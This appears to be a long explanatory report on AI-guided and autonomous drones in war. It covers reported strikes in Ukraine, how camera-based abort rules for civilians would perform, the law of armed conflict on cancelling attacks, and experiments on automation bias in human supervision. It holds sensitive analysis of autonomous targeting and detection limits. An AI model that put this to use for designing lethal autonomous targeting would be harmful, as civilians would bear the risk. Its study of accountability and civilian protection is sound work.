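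Future cases may be harder to document. Euromaidan Press reports that Beskrestnov found that an intercepted Molniya had a separate circuit to blow up the drone if someone opened its cover.

Even if the investigators are right about everything, it is arguable whether the drone was autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the laws of war, calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, so that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Hindustan Times applies this definition to Zaporizhzhia and says the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. But The Insider says they directed it to a specific petrol station. If the station was the target and the software only picked a tank within it, a lawyer could argue that the drone was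 semi-autonomous under the American definitions, which let software choose among targets in a group that an operator has selected.

### Would a live link have saved anyone?

The Russian operators chose a petrol station in a city, where anyone attacking in the daytime can expect customers and staff to be present. The choice was not a software error, since other stations in Zaporizhzhia came under attack the same day, and Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's account of similar attacks on stations in Kharkiv in May with another AI-guided drone, the V2U.

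If the drone had carried an antenna, its pilot would probably have seen cars and people at the station, and might well have attacked anyway. A skilled pilot might have steered around the apartment building and hit the propane tanks, possibly killing more people. Or the pilot might have been horrified and turned away. The evidence doesn't show which is most likely, although a unit that attacks petrol stations all day has presumably accepted that civilians will die.

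The strike is therefore weak evidence that pre-programming removed restraint a person would have shown. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that nobody could act on a change of mind after launch. The published accounts of the code mention objects to attack but nothing that would have made the drone turn back.

It also shows a limit of target profiles. The three people were sheltering near a building in the drone's flight path, away from the aim point, so even a perfect classifier for propane tanks would not have protected them. In UNN's article, another expert doubts that operators will disappear soon for a similar reason. A drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

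### The ten drones in "Terminator mode"

Ukraine may have used drones of this kind earlier, against soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 that about two years before, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in the east, in what he called "Terminator mode". The drones had no link to anyone, searched the area by themselves and attacked what they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed."

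He said pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

The story of these killings comes entirely from one man, who sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. A later Tom's Hardware article states the killings as fact, in a sentence that begins with what Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the Times. It is unclear from the wording whether Fedorov confirmed them or the article was repeating the earlier report.

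Drones without a link would not have sent video, so the lack of video from the ten drones is not evidence for or against the claim. It also means that nobody can check what they attacked. Small Wars Journal warns that an army using such weapons may have no operator logs or video feeds with which to investigate a suspected violation. The later flights could show bodies and a damaged truck, but in a heavily contested area they could not easily show what had caused each death.

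If the account is accurate, the target profile was extremely broad, and almost the only protection for anyone was the limit on the area where the drones could attack. A farmer who had stayed in that area, or a Russian soldier trying to surrender there, would have been safe only if the software failed to detect them.

An older report, published in 2021 by a United Nations panel of experts on Libya, is even vaguer. The panel wrote that forces there had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the weapons could attack without a data link. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating without a data link, and the manufacturer has said that an operator must approve each attack.

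### Could the drone be told to spare people?

As far as the accounts show, none of these drones had an instruction to avoid people. One reply to the critics is that the camera used to detect trucks could also detect human figures, and the program could break off the attack whenever it detected one. The drone would then respond to a child at the farm without a data link.

This objection is serious because software could react faster than a human supervisor. The supervisor in the earlier example needed ten seconds, in which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres. If software took half a second to detect the child and the drone took two more seconds to turn away, the drone could still avoid a child who appeared about 63 metres ahead.

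However, the camera first has to show the child clearly enough. The following figures assume a camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, looking at people side-on. They are based only on geometry, and a real camera loses further detail to blur, vibration and poor light.

| Distance to target | Time left at 25 metres per second | Height of a 1.7-metre adult | Height of a 1.1-metre child |
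|---|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 20 seconds | About 4 pixels | About 2 pixels |
| 300 metres | 12 seconds | About 6 pixels | About 4 pixels |
| 100 metres | 4 seconds | About 19 pixels | About 12 pixels |
| 50 metres | 2 seconds | About 38 pixels | About 24 pixels |

At 500 metres the child is a speck that could equally be a fence post. By the time the child has a recognisable shape, the drone has a few seconds left. From a steep angle the camera shows mostly heads and shoulders, so people look even smaller. A narrower lens would enlarge the child at the truck but might leave out the road where another child is approaching.

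A detector can miss a person or report one who isn't there. Here, unlike before, a lower threshold protects more people and cancels more attacks. Suppose an army launches 1,000 such drones, and a civilian comes into danger in 50 of the strikes. The detector misses the civilian in one in ten of those strikes and raises a false alarm in one in 20 of the others. The rule then stops 45 of the 50 dangerous strikes, along with about 48 that put no civilian in danger.

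The rule would protect civilians far better than having no rule. It would even do better than the human supervisor in the earlier example, who watched a single drone and could respond in time to only half of the civilians who appeared at a random moment. Software can therefore do at least this one part of a supervisor's job. But commanders would see more needless cancellations than justified ones, and a unit whose strikes are repeatedly cancelled because of shadows and scarecrows has a reason to raise the threshold or switch the rule off.

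The invented error rates are for whole flights. Tests of person detectors usually count errors per image or per person in a set of test pictures, and a small error rate per image can become a much larger one per flight. A detector that checks ten images a second for 20 seconds checks 200 images. If it raises a false alarm in one image in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the flight is about 18 per cent. A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring several detections in a row before the drone aborts, but this delays the abort when little time is left.

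Taking more pictures may not reveal people the drone has missed. A child behind the truck stays hidden until the camera angle changes. People inside a building or under a roof may never appear in the images, though the explosion can still reach them. The victims in Zaporizhzhia were sheltering, and a rule that checked only the area around the propane tanks might not have covered them.

The drone also needs somewhere to go after it aborts. A loitering munition can circle and wait, as the Switchblade does when its operator cancels the strike. A drone that is low on power or too close to the target to turn safely has to come down with its explosive on board, and without a link no operator can choose where.

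### Detecting a person is easier than recognising a civilian

A person detector identifies shapes that look human. The army truck at the farm probably has a driver, and soldiers may be unloading it. If the drone aborts whenever it detects a person, it will rarely attack a truck in use, and an enemy who learns of the rule can protect a truck by posting a soldier beside it. The rule suits targets that normally have nobody near them, such as a parked radar or a remote fuel store. It makes no sense for drones meant to kill soldiers, like those Kokhanovskyy described. Operators who send drones to attack petrol stations would have little interest in installing it.

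An army that wants its drones to attack trucks but spare farmers needs software that can tell farmers from soldiers. A good camera might pick out a uniform or a rifle, but some farmers wear old army jackets or carry guns, and some soldiers' coats hide their insignia. Whether someone is a civilian depends on who they are and what they do, and a camera can't show much of that. It also may not show whether the law protects a soldier because he is wounded and out of the fight, since a man lying beside a truck could instead be taking aim.

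People get these things wrong too, and machines might one day judge them better. But a supervisor who is unsure can watch a little longer, ask the unit on the ground whether the family has left the farm, or take into account that the figure is carrying a school bag. A program can use such evidence only if the drone can obtain it and somebody has prepared the program for it.

A programmer could avoid the problem by having the drone count people instead of identifying them, and abort if it detects more than two near the truck. That takes simpler software, but somebody has to choose the limit before launch, without knowing whether two people near the truck will be its crew or the farmer's children.

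## The legal duty to call off an attack when civilians appear

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military gain they expect, and to stop if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed. No treaty sets a number of civilians whose presence forbids an attack. The main text is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, which came into force in December 1978.

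### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction obliges attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a lorry's status can change within a day. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while the army uses it that way.

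The rule of proportionality limits attacks on military targets. It prohibits any attack that the attackers expect to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. Attackers may therefore lawfully kill civilians they know are present if the expected advantage is large enough, and the rule doesn't specify how much advantage justifies a given amount of harm. Attackers must weigh what they could foresee at the time of the attack, including indirect harm, such as a hospital running out of fuel because the attack stopped a delivery truck from reaching it.

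Precautions are the steps that put these principles into practice. Article 57 of the Protocol contains seven, according to a talk from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021). They include taking constant care to spare civilians, checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon and giving warnings. The sixth is to abort the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

That duty is in Article 57(2)(b). An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as an ambulance does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The arrival of one civilian may not be enough to require this. If a farmer walked past an important radar, the officer in charge might conclude that the attack was still proportionate. But Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions to minimise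 civilian harm, so the officer would probably have to let the farmer pass if waiting thirty seconds brought no military disadvantage.

### Who has to stop the attack

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel an attack. The preceding duty to verify targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) reports the Red Cross's explanation of its 1973 draft, which had a separate rule for those who launch an attack. The Red Cross considered this necessary because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong, or circumstances might have changed profoundly since.

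Switzerland and Austria argued at the diplomatic conference that only high commands could realistically carry out the duties in this part of Article 57. Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982 with a reservation on this point, and withdrew the reservation in 2005. According to Sari, most states now take a broader view. He quotes the British military manual, under which even a single soldier can be responsible, depending on whether that person "has any discretion in the way the attack is carried out".

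By that test, the duty falls on a pilot who can steer the drone away, a supervisor who has a veto, and an officer who launched the drone and can still recall it. A technician who sees the picture but has no control over the drone can't cancel the attack, though they can warn someone who can.

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. States outside the Protocol have to follow the rule only if it is also customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law lists the duty to cancel as Rule 19, which requires an attacker to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. The treaty clause does not include that qualification.

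Israel and the United States have both accepted duties like the one in Rule 19, although the Red Cross study that contains the rule is not itself law. Sari cites a 2006 ruling on targeted killings in which Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about any civilian whom the army accused of taking part in the fighting. American delegates argue at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Neither example is a word-for-word endorsement of Rule 19, but it would be hard for either government to claim that precautions bind only the parties to the Protocol. Customary law is no clearer than the treaty about how closely anyone must watch a strike.

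### When nobody is looking

On the narrowest interpretation of "becomes apparent", a person who could cancel a strike has no duty to act if they look away and don't see the civilians. An attacker could then escape the rule by switching off the camera.

International judges have used a less forgiving test for a related question. In the 2019 appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the former Bosnian Serb leader, they asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was in military use. A similar test for cancelling an attack would depend on what a reasonable person in the supervisor's position would have noticed. A supervisor who missed a bus in the middle of the screen could not use ignorance as a defence, unlike one who never had a picture that could have shown it.

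This kind of test doesn't settle whether the attacker should have arranged for someone to monitor the situation. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization that publishes guidance on the law of war, holds that attackers can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground. The ICRC wants them to keep collecting information up to the launch and, "to the extent feasible", during the attack.

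Military manuals take a similar approach to lists of approved targets. In a British example that Sari cites, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. Norway's manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. Under these rules, the officer in the earlier example, who approved eight trucks at dawn for attack at noon, should have checked the trucks again if possible.

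Software can also register evidence that no person sees. Suppose a drone's classifier labels an object "bus" with high confidence, but the program has no rule about buses. An army that relies on the classifier to verify its targets can hardly dismiss its detection of a bus as irrelevant. Still, nobody could have read the label during the dive, so any fault lies with the people who approved the program without such a rule.

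### What counts as feasible

A version of the rule in the Red Cross's draft said that planners "shall ensure" that they had properly identified their targets as military. Britain objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the conference instead required planners to do everything feasible. Many states define "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander who makes a reasonable mistake has therefore not necessarily broken the rule.

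The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists factors that can affect which precautions are feasible, including the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, how close civilians are and the protection of the attacker's own forces. New Zealand's manual adds the availability of reconnaissance. A better-equipped army can therefore have to do more to comply with the same rule. A unit with one surveillance drone and three battles to follow may have to leave a truck unwatched, but a unit with a spare drone overhead cannot justify doing so by a shortage of drones.

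Feasibility also affects the choice of weapon. The ICRC argues that if another weapon would have allowed a precaution, using an autonomous weapon does not by itself excuse omitting it, and that the rules may require the attacker to choose the other weapon. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer whom Sari cites, similarly concludes that if a crewed mission could meet the duty to verify targets and an autonomous one could not, the attacker should send the crew.

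### A bus stops beside the fuel truck

An officer sends a drone against an army fuel truck parked in a lay-by. A picture taken just before launch shows nobody nearby. Six minutes into the eight-minute flight, a bus with 40 passengers stops beside the truck, close enough for burning fuel to engulf it. The truck is still a military objective, but the army has plenty of other fuel trucks. If 40 deaths would clearly be excessive for destroying this one, the attack has become disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

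With a human in the loop, much depends on when the operator gives approval. An operator who approves only when the drone arrives will see the bus before approving and must refuse. An operator who approved at launch and still has a working link has two minutes to cancel or suspend the attack, and must do so. A loitering munition can circle until the bus drives on. If jamming cut the link after five minutes, the operator does not know about the bus and cannot stop the attack. The passengers die, but the operator has not breached the duty to cancel.

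With a human on the loop, the supervisor has the same duty as an operator who personally chose the truck. A supervisor who sees the bus and does nothing breaks the rule, because the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it. If the supervisor was watching one of nine other feeds, it may have been unreasonable to expect them to notice the bus. In that case, whoever assigned ten feeds to one person may have failed to take a feasible precaution.

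When the human is out of the loop, nobody can cancel the attack when the bus arrives, so the legal assessment must focus on the officer's decision to launch. The ICRC requires users of such weapons to assess beforehand every strike that could happen throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. A bus is foreseeable on a weekday at a lay-by with a bus stop, but it may not be on a road that soldiers have closed to traffic. In that case, the officer may have obeyed every rule even though 40 people died.

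Now suppose that a soldier on a nearby hill sees the bus and radios headquarters. The danger has become apparent to the attacking side, but nobody can reach the drone. Cancelling the attack is no longer feasible, so Rule 19 doesn't require it. Article 57(2)(b) doesn't mention feasibility, but it can hardly oblige people to do the impossible. The officer would still have to justify choosing a drone that nobody could stop.

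### Must an attacker keep watch?

On a strict reading of Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must watch the strike and keep some means of stopping it, because otherwise the duty to cancel would be too easy to avoid. The ICRC comes close to this position, arguing that instructions given before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions" and citing the duty to cancel as evidence. It concludes that autonomous weapons need to be designed so that the user can monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Sari also quotes the philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh, who considers precautions "inherently reliant on continuous human judgement".

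The ICRC nevertheless makes an exception for weapons that don't allow this kind of intervention, provided they have an effective mechanism for destroying or neutralising themselves and a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. It therefore does not treat every weapon that nobody can call back as unlawful. A self-destruct timer would have helped the bus passengers only if it had run out before impact. The ICRC also wants supervision written into a new treaty, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

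On a more permissive reading, only people who can stop the attack have a duty to do so, and careful planning can be enough. The wording partly supports this, because "if it becomes apparent" is a condition and does not itself require anyone to look. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar quoted by JURIST, finds no rules "which necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines". Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place. In the passage Sari cites, he requires them to define the parameters for the attack and make sure the robot has the information it needs to apply them.

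Under Sassòli's condition, the parameters for attacking the fuel truck might have to include "do not attack if a bus is within 100 metres". A drone that can recognise only fuel trucks would fail this condition on any road with ordinary traffic, so even the permissive reading would not allow its use there.

In Sari's view, an officer who sends a drone to search for army fuel trucks cannot complete the legal assessment before launch. He argues that the duty to verify concerns the particular vehicle that the weapon will hit, and knowing that army fuel trucks are lawful targets does not show that this vehicle is one. The officer cannot assess proportionality at launch either, because nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders without knowing which truck the drone will attack and what is around it.

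He describes three ways of making the later assessment. The drone could send information back to a person, which slows the attack. The software could judge proportionality itself, but almost everyone agrees that present systems cannot do this. Or designers could program the drone to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would also stop many lawful attacks.

Sari argues that, other things being equal, the duty requires people to be involved where they can feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine. It does not require this if involving them would slow the attack so much that it lost its military value, provided that the machine is good enough and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. His argument is about verification, but it also bears on the bus. It gives good reason to think that if a drone is to choose its own truck, a competent person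 or machine must check the scene after launch.

### The comparison with artillery

Artillery is a good counterexample for supporters of the permissive reading. A shell fired at the same truck may be in the air for about a minute, and the gunners can't call it back if the bus stops in that time. Hardly anyone thinks this makes artillery unlawful, so the duty to cancel can't require every weapon to be recallable.

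The duty can continue after the gun fires, because Article 57(2)(b) is about cancelling an attack, and an attack usually consists of more than one shell. If an observer reports the bus after the first round, the gunners have to stop before firing the next.

The usual reply to the artillery example is that a shell flies briefly to a point somebody has chosen, while a searching drone selects its target later. The difference in flight time alone can be large. If buses stop in the lay-by at random, on average once an hour, the chance that at least one stops during the shell's one-minute flight is under 2 per cent. For the drone's eight-minute flight, it is about 12 per cent. According to a comparison that Sari cites, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that targets radars, can search for two and a half hours, which would raise the chance to about 92 per cent.

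The choice of target matters too. Before firing the shell, somebody can examine the lay-by and its surroundings, but an officer who releases a searching drone has to consider every place in the search area where it might find a truck. Daniele Amoroso, another legal scholar whom Sari quotes, thinks settling proportionality at the planning stage is enough only for autonomous weapons that cannot loiter and fly deliberate, planned missions.

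Some weapons have only one of these two features. A cruise missile may fly for an hour to a building that planners chose. Sensor-fused munitions, which guns can deliver, search a small patch of ground for vehicles just before impact. The ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons, but the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not ban those that meet conditions such as carrying fewer than ten submunitions, each of which engages a single object and can destroy itself. So neither a long flight nor target selection by machine is enough to make a weapon unlawful.

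A better test is how much could have changed since a person last saw the target and its surroundings. The ICRC notes that such changes become more likely as the area gets larger, the operation longer and the situation more dynamic. By this test, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from a truck its pilot has just inspected is much like a shell, since it will hit within 20 seconds. A drone that searches a district for an hour is more like a landmine, which also stays active until something sets it off.

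Drones also differ from ordinary shells, which cannot be recalled, in that a recallable version may be available. An officer who chooses a drone without an antenna when one with a working abort command is available gives up a precaution that gunners firing shells never had, and needs a reason. Enemy jamming could be a good reason, since a link that fails before the drone arrives would not help the bus passengers. Saving on operators would be much harder to defend.

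## How well people supervise armed drones

A supervisor who has a working veto and enough time may still fail to use it. They may have stopped paying attention, lost track of what the drone is doing, or assumed that the software was more likely to be right than they were. An operator who has to approve each attack can fail in the same ways.

### Attention, understanding and deference

People find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. If a drone's software picks a wrong target once in 200 strikes, a supervisor who watches five strikes a day will see a mistake about once every 40 days. People with too little to do can become bored and complacent, as Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan note in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), an MIT study of simulated drones.

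Better software can make human supervision worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera of experiments on automation. The review found that people over-relied on automation more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot who flies a drone to a farm by hand sees the road, the house and the truck from several sides on the way. A supervisor who looks at the feed only when the drone locks on sees a truck, and has to work out the rest of the scene while the drone is diving.

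Supervisors who defer to the software can develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This causes two kinds of error. A supervisor may ignore a drone because no alert has sounded, or let it attack the wrong target because the software has labelled that target an enemy.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, disregarded the identification.

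### Approval against veto

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones by controlling them manually, approving the software's actions, or vetoing them. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that people performed best, and understood the situation best, when the software had to wait for their approval. A follow-up experiment by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference. Both experiments automated every task, from steering to mission planning, to the same degree, so they can't show whether approval matters for firing in particular.

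Cummings and Mitchell automated the flying for all participants and varied only the help they had with schedules and weapons. The 12 participants, recruited for military, pilot or drone experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, with one of three displays to help them. For the other three, the software armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. In each half-hour session, participants received a message that two or three targets had been withdrawn, so striking those targets would be a mistake.

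Participants struck seven withdrawn targets in a busy session with 13 unexpected events, and one in a quieter session with seven unexpected events. Assuming every participant reached every withdrawn target, those strikes were about 19 per cent of the possible mistakes in the busy session and 4 per cent in the quieter one.

The difference between the four groups was not statistically significant. People with a veto struck more withdrawn targets than two of the groups that fired by hand, and Cummings and Mitchell see this as evidence of automation bias. They think the veto group was content to let the computer fire without checking its actions against the latest orders. That is plausible, but the group with the most basic display also did badly, even though it fired by hand. Each group had three people, so one careless participant could have produced the pattern.

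The veto group understood the current situation better than the others, probably because they had less to do and could spend more time looking at the screens. This is evidence against the idea that automation always erodes understanding. A supervisor can apparently follow the battle well and still let through a strike that headquarters has cancelled. The two accounts of the experiment disagree about how the researchers measured understanding. According to the paper, they used participants' answers to questions. According to the longer report by Mitchell and colleagues, they dropped those answers as questionable and used observers' ratings.

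Mitchell and colleagues cite the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which crews often ran in a mode that attacks unless someone vetoes it in time. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

These deaths show the harm a wrong engagement can do when nobody stops it, but they are weaker evidence of automation bias. The crews may have trusted the machine too much, had too little time, or had no information that contradicted it. They could also have been using a different mode than usual. Requiring approval would have helped only if someone had then found a reason to refuse.

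### How many drones one person can supervise

A simple estimate compares how long a drone can fly without attention with how long it needs attention when its turn comes:

> number of drones = 1 + (time alone ÷ time per visit)

If each drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, one person could in theory supervise ten. But the supervisor may be busy with another drone when one needs help, may take time to work out what it is doing, or may not notice that it needs help. If these delays add 20 seconds each time a drone needs attention, the estimate falls to four.

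*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (posted online in 2014) measured the effect of such delays in a simulation. Including them reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Even where supervisors only had to veto, the estimate fell by 36 per cent, which would reduce ten drones per supervisor to six.

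Participants in the MIT experiment had similar trouble noticing when a drone needed attention, which accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busy one. One overloaded participant tried to keep up with all four drones and left one circling a target for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following the plan. He missed six targets, while another overloaded participant, who concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three.

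Cummings and Mitchell think narrowing one's attention like this is the better way to cope. But it could be dangerous when the operator only has a veto, because a neglected drone attacks, while one that needs approval waits. This seems a better argument for requiring approval than the experiments that compare the two systems directly, and it becomes stronger with every drone added.

These estimates also overstate how many drones one person can supervise while protecting civilians, because they are based on keeping the drones on their missions. A supervisor could manage six drones well by that standard and still be watching the wrong feed when a child appears.

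### When the machine contradicts the person

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people stand by their initial judgement. Participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

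The robot's opinions were random. It contradicted participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Experiment 1: university sample | Experiment 2: online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold back when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
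| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the first experiment, a life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. In the second, people still changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine whose assessments appeared only in a text box.

Participants who changed their answers were not necessarily careless. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time, and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, should expect their own answer to be correct in only about 39 per cent of disagreements, if the two make their mistakes independently. Changing it is therefore sensible. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They could not discover that it was guessing, because nobody told them which answers had been right.

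Holbrook and colleagues reply that the robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and that its constant disagreement might have made them suspicious. They also acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. It tested memory of a brief image, whereas an operator with live video can usually look again. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that the thought of killing the wrong people influenced them somewhat.

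For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice they could check for themselves, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst. Automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

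Soldiers may be more sceptical of a robot's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, none of the participants who received ethical advice from a robot mentioned following it blindly. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. But this finding relies on what people said about their own reasoning, and Holbrook's participants might also have denied following the robot blindly.

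Another participant called the system "useful for intel". This attitude would leave room for automation bias in a drone strike. An officer might refuse to let software decide whether killing a farmer is justified, yet accept its report that the man beside the truck is a soldier. If the man is a farmer, the officer would then be judging whether to kill a soldier when they should be judging whether to kill a civilian.

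### Measuring what the person adds

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine's help. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

> person's share = uncertainty about the person's choice once the machine's output is known ÷ uncertainty about it beforehand

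The operator's share is zero if they always do what the software recommends, because anyone who knows the recommendation can then predict the choice. It rises to 100 per cent if the choice has nothing to do with the recommendation.

The share falls quickly as the operator agrees with the software more often. If the software recommends attacking in half of all cases, and the operator overrides recommendations to attack as often as recommendations not to, the share is about 47 per cent when the operator follows the advice 90 per cent of the time. It is about 8 per cent when the operator follows the advice 99 per cent of the time.

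Douer and Meyer tested their predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv, using a factory-inspection task. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how a system had classified it. One system classified 87 per cent of items correctly and another 69 per cent. The researchers made the rectangles easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the others.

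| Person's task | System | Share if the person used the system optimally | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Worse | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Better | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Worse | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Better | 47% | 60% |

The second row weakens the case for giving people a large part in these decisions. The students relied on the better system much less than they should have, and would have made better decisions by copying it. Unlike Holbrook's participants, they learned after each answer whether it was correct, but they still gave their own judgement too much weight. An army that simply told its supervisors to overrule the software more often could therefore hit more wrong targets.

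The share measures how much a supervisor contributes independently, not how good the contribution is, so a supervisor with a low share may still be useful. An officer who rejects one strike in a hundred because there is a school bus in the picture could have the same share as an officer who rejects one in a hundred at random.

In the factory task, the person and the system judged the same item. A drone supervisor may have information that the software lacks, such as a call from a unit near the farm, and can then contribute even if the software recognises trucks very well. A supervisor who sees only a label and an outline can contribute little. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not ensure a meaningful contribution.

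### Twenty seconds to approve a target

Requiring an officer to approve each strike prevents attacks when the officer isn't paying attention, but not when the officer approves out of habit. Press reports described something close to habitual approval in Israel's war in Gaza, where officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each target suggested by Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants and recommends people to attack. Israel denied the account.

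Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 report by Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. The 20-second figure is therefore an allegation, too uncertain to support much.

If the reported twenty seconds per target is accurate, an officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. Twenty seconds may be enough to catch an obvious error, such as a child's photograph in the file, but not to read the intelligence on somebody and look for reasons to doubt it. A human would still be in the loop, but the approval would protect hardly anyone. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises "little,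 if any, judgment".

Kahn and colleagues' version would put more of the responsibility on the commanders who decided how much doubt to accept, but it would not necessarily make the individual checks thorough.

Other armies also have reasons to approve targets faster. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that helps identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used 20 people, while the older cell needed more than 2,000 support staff. Software may have taken over much of the routine work, but each person has far more recommendations to check.

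### What improves supervision

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The best recent evidence for this comes from Kahn and colleagues, who repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers after advice in 6.5 per cent of cases, against 11.6 per cent for the public. (A table in the same paper gives 14 and 23 per cent, but the ratio is similar.)

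Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The public made almost no distinction between the two.

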